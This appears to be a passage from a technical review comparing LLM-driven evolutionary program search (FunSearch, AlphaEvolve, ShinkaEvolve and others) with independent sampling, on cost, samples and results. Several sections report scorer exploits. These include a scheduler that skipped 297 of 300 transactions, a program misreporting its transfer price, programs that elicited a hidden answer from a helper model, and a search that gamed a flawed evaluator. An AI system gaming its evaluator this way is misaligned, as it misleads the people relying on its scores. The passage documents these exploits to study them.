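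The grid problem also shows how sensitive FunSearch is to the skeleton. When the skeleton removed points from a full grid instead of adding them to an empty one, the evolved functions did worse on average than random choice. Requiring the sets to be symmetric raised the best result on a 32-by-32 grid from 46 points to 52, compared with a known maximum of 56.

Mathematicians have since used FunSearch on a question that had received much less attention. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of permutations (reorderings of n objects) with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. About $10 of FunSearch runs with a small Mistral model produced a program that, after a manual adjustment, reached 2n − 5. That matched the team's own construction for odd n and fell one short for even n. Occasional runs with larger models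 seemed no better. The team then switched to AlphaEvolve, which evaluated only 3,000 to 5,000 programs, at a cost of about $70, and found a construction whose value grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. The team also changed the prompt and the scoring, so the improvement is not due to AlphaEvolve alone.

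## AlphaEvolve's fewer samples and longer evaluations

In May 2025, about a year and a half after FunSearch, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which needs far fewer samples and can spend far longer testing each one. Novikov and colleagues compare the typical behaviour of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model may change | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
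| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Testing one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

Accelerators are chips built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, such as GPUs and Google's own TPUs.

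An AlphaEvolve user marks the blocks of a program that the model may change, and those blocks can contain the entire algorithm. The user can also add expert advice to the prompt. A language model suggests further instructions, called meta-prompts, which AlphaEvolve stores and evolves in a separate database. AlphaEvolve therefore gives a capable model much more code and guidance than FunSearch's prompts did.

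AlphaEvolve used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better ideas. Novikov and colleagues still aimed for volume, designing the software to propose and evaluate as many ideas as possible within a computing budget.

AlphaEvolve introduced all these changes together, so the roughly thousandfold drop in samples cannot be credited to any one of them. The table also describes typical behaviour on different problems rather than comparing the two systems on the same cap set search.

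### Many candidates in one sample

Some of the drop comes from what counts as a sample. In search mode, the model writes a program that searches for a solution, and the evaluator lets that program run for a fixed time. With circle packing and a limit of 1,000 seconds, one turn might go like this:

1. AlphaEvolve has a best packing so far, with radii that add up to 2.60.
2. The model reads some earlier search programs and writes a new one, which moves two neighbouring circles at a time and recomputes the radii.
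3. The evaluator gives this program the 2.60 packing and starts the clock.
4. The program tries millions of arrangements and keeps the best, which reaches 2.61.
5. The program's score is 2.61, and the next search program starts from the new packing.

The final packing often comes from a chain of such programs. Early ones make large improvements to a crude starting packing, and later ones make fine adjustments.

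Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner explain this design in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A call to a language model is usually far slower and more expensive than testing one construction. Searching among programs can still be worthwhile because many good constructions can be described in short programs. But when a test takes very little compute, a conventional search can try so many constructions that it is hard to beat. In search mode, one slow call to the model starts a search that tests many constructions with little compute.

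The researchers came up with search mode after an earlier approach failed. On the first problem they attempted, the model proposed one mathematical function per call, and the calls were the bottleneck. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also score thousands of simple variations on the proposed function. This did poorly because the variations were fixed in advance. In search mode, the model decides how to generate them.

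If each of 2,000 search programs in an AlphaEvolve run tests a million arrangements, the run tests 2 billion in total. FunSearch's two million programs for I(15, 10) built one set each. The AlphaEvolve run would therefore test a thousand times as many constructions, although the model wrote only a thousandth as many programs.

Search mode also makes G, the gain from judgment, harder to interpret. Each program starts from the best construction so far, so later programs benefit from earlier results even if the model ignores its prompt. G includes this benefit because independent sampling would start from scratch each time. To measure how much the model gains from reading earlier programs, AlphaEvolve could be compared with a baseline that writes each search program from the task description alone but still starts it from the best construction so far.

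### Evaluator-hours compared

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's sample efficiency makes 100-hour evaluations feasible. Such a search may take more or less computing than FunSearch, depending on how long its evaluations are. FunSearch's run for I(15, 10) used 160 evaluators for an estimated two days, or 160 × 48 = 7,680 evaluator-hours. The table below assumes 2,000 samples for AlphaEvolve because Novikov and colleagues give no figure more precise than "thousands".

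| Search | Samples | Time per evaluation | Evaluator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2,000,000 | about 14 seconds | 7,680 |
| AlphaEvolve, 1,000-second searches | 2,000 (assumed) | 1,000 seconds | about 560 |
| AlphaEvolve, 100-hour evaluations | 2,000 (assumed) | 100 hours | 200,000 |

AlphaEvolve would use about a fourteenth of FunSearch's evaluator time with 1,000-second searches, and 26 times as much with 100-hour evaluations. The two systems would use the same amount if each of AlphaEvolve's 2,000 evaluations took about 3.8 hours.

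These figures are rough. The AlphaEvolve search for hypercubes in Bruhat intervals evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and using those counts would multiply the last two rows by 1.5 to 2.5. The hardware may also differ. FunSearch's hours were on ordinary servers, and an accelerator can do far more arithmetic in an hour. The 100 hours is what the researchers consider acceptable, and AlphaEvolve can drop weak candidates after a short first test, so few programs might get the full time.

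Long evaluations also limit how far one idea can build on another. AlphaEvolve's best-known program, for multiplying matrices, took 15 successive changes. If scoring each change took 100 hours, the scoring alone would take about two months. Novikov and colleagues therefore recommend splitting long evaluations across many machines, which shortens the wait but leaves the total amount of computation the same.

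### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The starting program in every prompt | Both |
| No context | No problem-specific material in the prompt | Both |
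| Small model only | One small model instead of the mixture | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | The model could change only the loss function, which measures a candidate's error | Matrices |
| No meta-prompts | No instructions suggested by a model | Matrices |

The full system did better than every reduced version, and the researchers concluded that each part contributes significantly. The result for the small-model version differs from FunSearch, where the choice of model seemed to matter little.

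However, the evidence is thin because each version had three runs per task. Even if removing a part made no difference, all three runs of the full system would beat all three runs of the reduced one one time in twenty. Averaging over several matrix sizes or dimensions makes the curves steadier but doesn't add independent runs.

The researchers also plot scores against the fraction of the compute budget spent, without giving the budget in samples, tokens or hours. Readers can compare versions but cannot tell whether "no evolution" failed after 500 samples or 50,000. The researchers describe that version only as one that keeps feeding the model the same starting program. If its kissing-number searches still began from the best arrangement found so far, it kept some benefit from earlier results. Other groups have since run larger comparisons of evolution and independent sampling on similar systems.

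### Results in mathematics and at Google

The standard way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It also improved the record for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve did this by evolving programs that search for multiplication methods. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points, then scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them.

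Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the 48-step method has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were small. The record for 26 circles rose from 2.634 to 2.6358, and the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. The proven upper bound is 868.

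An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a few lines of arithmetic that help decide which machine in Google's data centres takes each incoming job. The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads. The rule has since recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. These would otherwise sit unused, for example because a machine had run out of memory while its processors were still free.

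AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for dividing up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. Candidate rules were scored by their running time on real TPUs. The researchers had collected a set of matrix shapes, and they used half for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the multiplication 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. According to Novikov and colleagues, the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

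Savings on this scale can justify a search that uses a great deal of computing time. In a hypothetical fleet of a million machines, saving 0.7 per cent would free 7,000 machine-hours every hour. At that rate, the savings would offset a search of 200,000 machine-hours in a little over a day, however many samples it took.

### Sixty-seven problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems and tested how its settings affect a run. They mostly ran these tests on an autocorrelation inequality, where the task is to find a function whose overlap with reversed and shifted copies of itself has as low a peak as possible. Candidate functions are quick to score, and AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

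One test varied the number of parallel threads, each making its own calls to the model, from 2 to 20. The researchers ran 100 experiments with 2 threads and 10 experiments with 20 threads. The results were noisy, but runs with more threads beat the old record sooner, though they needed more calls in total to do so.

This is indirect evidence that calls benefit from earlier results. If every call were an independent draw, the expected number of calls needed for a success would be the same whether they ran one after another or all at once. Calls that run at the same time cannot use each other's results, so each is worth less. However, part of the benefit may come from the best construction that each search passes to the next, and not from anything the model learns by reading earlier programs.

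The researchers also compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, and this ratio tended to be larger on harder problems. Running the cheaper model many times was still the least expensive way to beat the old record on the autocorrelation problem, costing a few dollars in total.

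Those few dollars cover only the model. Every call also leads to an evaluation, so the cheap model needs twice as much evaluator time. If both models use the same number of tokens per call, a strong call costs 15 to 30 times as much as a cheap one, and the strong model becomes cheaper overall once an evaluation costs more than about 13 to 28 cheap calls. A quick mathematical test may never cost that much, but a 100-hour evaluation easily would.

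The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem about Nikodym sets. For every point in a finite space, a Nikodym set contains nearly all of a line through that point. Yet some runs with only strong models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are usually worse.

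More computing time was enough to make progress on some problems. For a related autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. When Georgiev and colleagues resumed their run, AlphaEvolve also began to use gradients after a few hours, and several hours later it reached 0.961. For circle packing, they describe further improvement in the later decimal places as "largely a function of computational investment".

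### Hints, loopholes and failures

Advice from people often made more difference than the choice of model. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that a good hint almost always significantly improved the result.

The Erdős discrepancy problem, for example, asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s. For any step d, the running total of entries d, 2d, 3d and so on must never go above 2 or below −2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 entries. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed. The researchers then suggested sequences that are at least roughly multiplicative, in which the entry at position 6, for instance, is the product of the entries at positions 2 and 3. With that hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same time.

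A hint can help even if it contains no method. In one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve matched the best known size only after the researchers told it a construction of that size was possible. In a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, it beat the record only after they gave it working code for a known construction.

AlphaEvolve also depended on advice for a problem that Ellenberg and colleagues had tried with FunSearch, which is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points on a 64-by-64 grid and suspected that 112 were possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably close to symmetric, with most points near the edges, and after a few days it found 112. As with FunSearch's symmetric cap sets,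 human judgment had narrowed the search to a more promising region.

Flawed evaluators caused trouble several times. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find graphs (networks of points and links) with as few triangles as possible for each density of links. The evaluator joined 100 results with straight lines and gave better scores for less area under the lines. The true limit is a curve with upward bulges, so a straight line between two points on the curve can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its results to cut off as much area as possible and scored better than the mathematical optimum. After the researchers changed the scoring rule, the search converged to the correct curve.

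In another experiment, an evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the function. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed it. More samples make such exploits easier to find, and selection by score then spreads them.

The researchers also describe many failures, some more informative than others. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about patterns in graphs, but those conjectures may be true, in which case more searching would not have helped.

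The discrepancy problem is more revealing, because AlphaEvolve stopped at a sequence of length 380 when one of length 1,160 is known to exist. In a problem that compares the sums and differences of a set of whole numbers, it reached about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. Mathematicians already had a better construction, a high-dimensional simplex (the equivalent of a triangle in many dimensions), which gives 1.2715. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had the time to look for it, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

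### How much effort the results took

Davis called the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and asked how it had come about. Novikov and colleagues had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, leaving out more than 37 others. To help outsiders judge the results, Davis asked for the full list, along with the human time, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources behind each success and failure. The number of attempts matters because a record found on the first attempt is better evidence of judgment than one found after a hundred.

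Georgiev and colleagues answered much of this. They describe every problem they tried, including some they tried only briefly. Davis had wondered whether the team had tried the kissing number problem only in 11 dimensions, where there was plenty of room for improvement, and the later study covers dimensions 1 to 11. They say preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem, and they often explain which hints they tried and in what order.

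The paper's information on computing is much patchier. It mentions a few dollars for one problem, a few hundred iterations for another and a few days for a third, but gives no consistent count of samples, runs and evaluator-hours for each problem. Readers can therefore see where AlphaEvolve succeeded, but they can't calculate how many samples a typical success took.

When Davis wrote, nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve to measure this. Google has since made it available to its cloud customers, at a price that depends on task size and search length, as the Chinese technology site IT168 reported in July 2026.

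A later study, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), does report the model's total token use. It used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop programs that play many games. Each run evaluated about 6,400 candidates before finding its best search method. Each run also used about 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens, which would cost about $5,400 at list prices. The output tokens include the model's reasoning and its attempts to repair faulty code.

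That is about 84 cents per candidate, before any evaluation costs. FunSearch's two million programs would have cost $800 to $1,400, including evaluation. The game-playing study used about 300 times fewer samples but cost roughly four to seven times as much. The tasks, models and pricing all differ, so this is weak evidence of which system is more efficient. The price per sample also varies greatly within AlphaEvolve, since the hypercube search cost only about 2 cents per program.

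## Evolutionary search against independent sampling at equal budgets

The developers' ablations of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve had too few runs to show how much a system gains from building on earlier programs. In 2026 several outside groups ran larger tests, mostly with open-source systems. They gave evolutionary search and a simpler method the same budget and compared the best programs each produced. The budget can be measured in money, samples, tokens or hours, and the choice affects which method looks better.

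### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and allowed each method $20 per problem. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, which its developers designed to need few samples. One of the two baselines was independent sampling, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same task description every time. The other was sequential conditioned sampling, which works as follows:

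1. The model writes 20 programs from the task description alone.
2. The evaluator runs and scores them.
3. For the next 20 programs, the software picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully and adds them to the prompt with their scores.
4. After ten such generations, the search starts again from scratch.

The software is as likely to put a poor program in the prompt as a good one, so any advantage over independent sampling comes from the model's use of scored examples.

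| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
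| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied, perhaps only because any method can reach the best possible score on them. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while the sequential method won on four and lost on three. These results are better evidence that a simple way of using earlier programs is enough than that earlier programs are useless.

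The evidence is also thin because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem. It divided its calls among three Gemini models, two of them cheaper than the one that wrote all the baselines' programs. On the other hand, the researchers tuned its settings after finding that the defaults were not competitive, and Robert Lange, who helped develop ShinkaEvolve, assisted with its runs. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their samples can run in parallel.

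On ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems that call for good approximate solutions, each method had a budget of 50 programs. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 problems. Because the sample counts were equal, this suggests a G below 1, meaning that ShinkaEvolve would have performed better without using its earlier results. Gideoni and colleagues offer two possible reasons but tested neither. ShinkaEvolve sometimes asks for an edit to part of a file, which may be less efficient than a full rewrite when there are only 50 tries. A chain of edits may also commit the search to a poor early idea.

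Independent sampling did far worse in machine-learning competitions. The two baselines were compared with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, and each method had 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten past contests from the website Kaggle. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on 2 of the 10, and the sequential method did so on 6. The contest data had so many small complications that a fresh program almost never ran without errors, so the researchers let both baselines debug each program until it worked. Even the "independent" programs therefore benefited from feedback from error messages.

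### Hints and search spaces

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the search method matters less than what people supply before the search starts. Part of their evidence comes from the expert hints in the prompt that seemed to help ShinkaEvolve with circle packing. When they gave the same hints to the baselines, both scored worse, with independent sampling falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and the sequential method from 2.6359 to 2.621.

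They suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes, which differ from those of other methods. An exact routine for computing the best radii did help independent sampling. With that routine in the prompt, 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt therefore partly measures the prompts.

The search space had a larger effect. For example, rewriting the uncertainty inequality problem improved all three methods' results equally. AlphaEvolve's formulation builds each function from four standard polynomials, and searching within it had lowered the best known bound by only 0.0002. The rewrite allowed eight polynomials, rescaled to keep the arithmetic stable, and lowered the bound by another 0.0039. The researchers also made the search space for circle packing smaller by capping every radius at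 0.1, and all three methods then stopped at the same packing, whose radii totaled 2.514.

Beck and colleagues found the same effect by accident. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, every method they tried stalled at about 96 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. Their starting program, taken from earlier work, searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. After they removed that program, described the right kind of set in the prompt, switched to another model and allowed more running time, the score rose to 99 per cent. Several things changed at once, but the original starting program had clearly pointed the search in the wrong direction.

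### What a sample costs in tokens

A budget in dollars covers the cost of everything the model reads and writes. Many studies count samples instead. *ExpEvolve* (2026), for example, compares a new system with ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling at about 200 programs each, but does not count the extra model calls the new system makes to propose and judge ideas.

Oved and colleagues at IBM measured how much such counting leaves out. They reviewed the logs of 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini wrote programs for five tasks under three evolutionary methods: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each combination of task and method had 40 runs of 200 samples. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

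Each evolved sample used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and method, and each independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. At equal sample counts, evolution used 5.7 times as many tokens on average, because its prompts grow during a run and it makes extra calls for retries and for steering the search. On one task, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens for the same number of samples as the evolutionary method that used the fewest.

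With equal token budgets, evolutionary search led independent sampling by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 combinations and narrowly lost on one. It led by 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points to be placed in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

These percentages compare scores, and a small difference in score can represent a large difference in effort. On circle packing, EvoX reached at most about 2.636, so its 4 per cent lead puts the best independent sample at roughly 2.53. The crude starting grid scores about the same, so the 4 per cent covers nearly the whole distance from that grid to a world record.

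Oved and colleagues also report how much the last doubling of independent samples raised the score. Dividing each lead by that gain, on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough idea of how many more doublings independent sampling would need to catch up:

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples | Doublings needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23 to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |
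| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 0.00% | No sign of catching up |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Cloudcast (moving data between cloud regions) | −1 to 5% | 3.63% | 1.4 at most |
| PRISM (scheduling servers that run language models) | about 0% | 0.38% | about 0 |

Nine doublings means about 500 times as many samples, and fifteen means about 33,000 times as many. The estimates assume that every doubling would help as much as the last, although in practice the gains usually shrink. The estimates are too rough to give a value for G, but they show that "5 per cent or less" does not necessarily mean "hardly any advantage". The advantage was small on Cloudcast and PRISM, but on transaction scheduling it may have been worth a factor of twenty or more.

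Matching budgets by tokens instead of samples also changed the scores less than the sixfold difference in tokens per sample suggests. With faulty winners removed, evolution's average lead was 9 per cent at equal samples and 7 per cent at equal tokens. Independent sampling had mostly stopped improving, so extra tries added little. Token budgets also don't count evaluation, and independent sampling runs about six times as many evaluations at equal tokens.

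The result also depends on the model. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again found that evolution had a large lead on Heilbronn (17 to 26 per cent) and a smaller one on circle packing (1 to 7 per cent). They repeated the other three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found much larger leads than with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, evolution's lead rose from almost nothing to between 53 and 59 per cent. Across all three models, evolution led by more than 5 per cent on 17 of 30 combinations, so the figure of 12 in 15 is more a result about GPT-5 mini than about evolutionary search in general.

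### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

Before these corrections, the most impressive result in the logs was AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling, 5.06 times the best independent score. The task supplies three workloads of 100 database transactions each and rewards orders that finish quickly. Oved and colleagues explain in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the evaluator never checked whether the schedule included every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297.

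This is a scorer exploit, a candidate that gets a high score without doing the task. In the token study, Oved and colleagues re-ran the leading programs from both sides and accepted only those that scheduled all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's lead shrank from fivefold to 2 per cent. OpenEvolve's fell from 14 per cent to 2 per cent, because its best program had also left out some transactions. EvoX's best programs had scheduled every transaction, and its lead stayed at 4 per cent.

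The best program relied on an exploit in only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task, but in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. On Cloudcast, a program that misreported its own transfer price inflated EvoX's lead from 5 to 8 per cent. Circle packing and Heilbronn did not have this problem because their evaluators check the solution itself, so the large leads on Heilbronn are real improvements.

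### More runs or longer runs

A budget of 8,000 samples allows forty runs of 200 samples or four runs of 2,000. Adding runs is a form of independent sampling in which each sample is a whole search, because the runs share nothing and the user keeps the best. Longer runs give each search more feedback to build on. The split that works best is therefore another indication of how much feedback helps.

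In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues used the same logs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of samples into runs. With 800 samples on Cloudcast, all three methods did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 samples each, so feedback was still helping after more than a hundred steps. On PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 samples and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. But scores on PRISM hardly vary, so this difference is not very meaningful. A single full run of either method averaged about 26.25, and the best of forty averaged 26.26.

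AdaEvolve's best split on transaction scheduling was 19 runs of 40 samples. This is probably another effect of the exploit, which the researchers left in the data for this study. The exploit appears early in a few runs, so the best way to find it is to start many short runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) also finds, on three geometric problems, that the best split depends on the task. Neither study offers a way to find the best split without trying many.

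One practical compromise is to start many runs and stop the weak ones early. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, found that a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final rank well in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem. They simulated a policy that starts 12 runs with varied search methods, then cuts them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. This policy uses the same total budget as five full runs. It scored 85.75 per cent on average, against 84.35 per cent for five full runs of a simple method. The modest gain came from allocating the budget differently, with no change to the model or its prompts.

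### Editing only the best program

Elaborate evolutionary systems use databases, islands and rules for maintaining variety. To test how much these parts add, Gupta and colleagues started with a greedy search, in which the model always edits the best program so far, and built up two such systems one part at a time. Their study is by far the largest of its kind, with 30 search methods, 12 combinations of model and problem, and 3.1 million samples.

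None of the more complicated methods was reliably better than greedy search across the 12 combinations. The most promising one edited the best program 80 per cent of the time and a random earlier program otherwise. It beat greedy search on most combinations in 91 per cent of resampled comparisons, but the evidence disappeared once the researchers corrected for testing so many methods. The complete OpenEvolve-style system ranked last and won in only 3 per cent of the resampled comparisons. The study didn't include independent sampling, so its results can help in choosing between kinds of feedback but don't show whether feedback helps at all.

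Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling, their own version of greedy search. It beat repeated edits to the starting program on circle packing, tied with them on sums and differences of sets, and did best on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, though by a narrower margin. Each method had only three runs. The researchers then tried adding stored programs, separate subpopulations, a preference for unusual programs and the output from running the code to the search. None gave a significant advantage on the Erdős problem, and most lowered the score.

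Hill Sampling's best packing reached a total radius of 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, after 14 rounds of 512 edits each. The winning program is therefore the product of at most 14 successive improvements, each the best of 512 attempts, which shows how sampling volume and judgment about what to build on can work together. The run generated about 7,200 programs with a 20-billion-parameter model in under five hours on eight GPUs.

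### When feedback pays

Oved and colleagues' explanation for the Heilbronn result is that a search can improve a good arrangement of points many times in small steps, while on the other tasks a new program is often almost as good as one that has been revised many times. The scoring rule makes this plausible. The score is the area of the smallest of the 165 triangles formed by eleven points, and moving a point to enlarge one triangle can easily shrink another. A good arrangement is therefore hard to produce in one attempt but can be approached by repeated correction.

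Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Independent sampling lost to ShinkaEvolve on five problems, and the gap was largest on Heilbronn, at about 6 per cent. The length of the path may not fully explain that gap, though. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote independent programs for Heilbronn, only 1,612 of 8,000 produced a valid arrangement, compared with 5,988 for circle packing. An evolutionary search starts from a program that already works, so some of its lead may come from wasting fewer tries.

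How much a model gains from evolution also depends on how good its first attempts are. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained far more on Cloudcast than GPT-5 mini did. If a model's first attempts are already close to the best it can do, feedback can improve them only slightly.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared evolution with independent sampling, giving each method ten runs of 64 samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide a 5G cell's radio capacity among four services with guaranteed speeds and a fifth that gets the remainder. Signals fade and recover, and there is never enough capacity to meet all four guarantees at once. Independent sampling improved little after the first few draws, while evolution was still improving when the samples ran out.

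The researchers then tested the winning programs on signal patterns that the search had not used. On a scale where 0 is a simple fixed rule and 100 is a controller with perfect knowledge of the current signal, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple fixed rule | 51.0% |
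| Rule written by hand | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the hand-written rule | 64.9% |

Evolution from scratch did twice as well as independent sampling, but results varied so much between runs that the difference is only a little over twice its standard error. The two methods used equal numbers of samples but not of tokens, although the flat curve for independent sampling suggests that a few hundred more samples would not have closed the gap quickly. The further rise to 51.0 per cent is partly due to people, because the fixed rule contains the formula linking signal quality to speed, which the task description leaves out.

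In the same study, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari read one of the evolved programs and saw that a single number made it overestimate the network's speed fivefold. Correcting that number raised the program's score from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than any search method's average. The search had scored the program and its relatives many times without finding the error.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, come closest to isolating why feedback helps. They noticed that evolutionary search does two things at once: it tells the model what went wrong, and it lets the model edit the best version so far. They separated the two in 1,750 short runs, each limited to 8 or 12 evaluations, on tasks such as writing instructions for another model or short Python programs. On five tasks, the starting version left out rules that the model could learn only from its failures. With GPT-4.1 mini, average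 accuracy on those tasks was

- 34 per cent when the model got no feedback;
- 51 per cent when it saw four failures of the starting version and rewrote that version each time;
- 94 per cent when it edited the best version so far and saw four of that version's failures.

The final step is large because the evaluator shows four different failures once a version handles the first four, and the edited text keeps what the model has already learned. Over a run, the model saw between 46 and 86 per cent of the test cases this way, compared with 17 to 25 per cent when it kept returning to the starting version. On two other tasks, which the model could already do well without feedback, editing the best version added at most one percentage point.

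Feedback without accumulation can make results worse. On a task of reading durations such as "1h 30m", showing the model four failures lowered accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent, because the model wrote code for the formats it had seen and dropped others that it would have handled without seeing the failures. Yang and Shi designed most of their tasks to have hidden rules, which favours methods that accumulate knowledge, so the size of the gain would not carry over to circle packing. But the other studies also suggest that feedback helps when a fresh attempt falls well short, when the evaluator reveals something the model did not know, and when each new version can keep the earlier gains.

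### Would larger budgets change the result?

A $20 run may be weak evidence about a system that Google DeepMind runs on its own hardware. AlphaEvolve's published scores are better than ShinkaEvolve's on most of the nine problems. On the kissing number, none of the $20 methods got past 438, far short of both AlphaEvolve's 593 and the previous record. AlphaEvolve's runs probably had both a larger budget and more expert knowledge in the prompt, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone.

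The token study gives this objection some support. Its comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used in total. Evolution was still improving at that point and independent sampling had nearly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues describe evolution's measured leads as lower bounds. FunSearch's best run on I(15, 10) also kept improving slowly until late in its budget.

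Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were normal or generous for the field, since ShinkaEvolve's developers had spent about $12 on their circle-packing run. They also cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues on proving open mathematical theorems, where a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That result is a good argument against elaborate systems, but it doesn't support independent sampling, because the simple method also built on its earlier attempts.

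The gap in sample counts is smaller than the objection implies. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of samples, and Beck and colleagues gave each method about 5,000 on the Erdős problem, 13,000 on circle packing and 38,000 on sums and differences of sets. At those volumes, editing the best program beat or tied with starting over with each sample. Larger budgets therefore seem likely to widen feedback's lead over independent sampling, but they would not necessarily give elaborate evolution an edge over simple editing.

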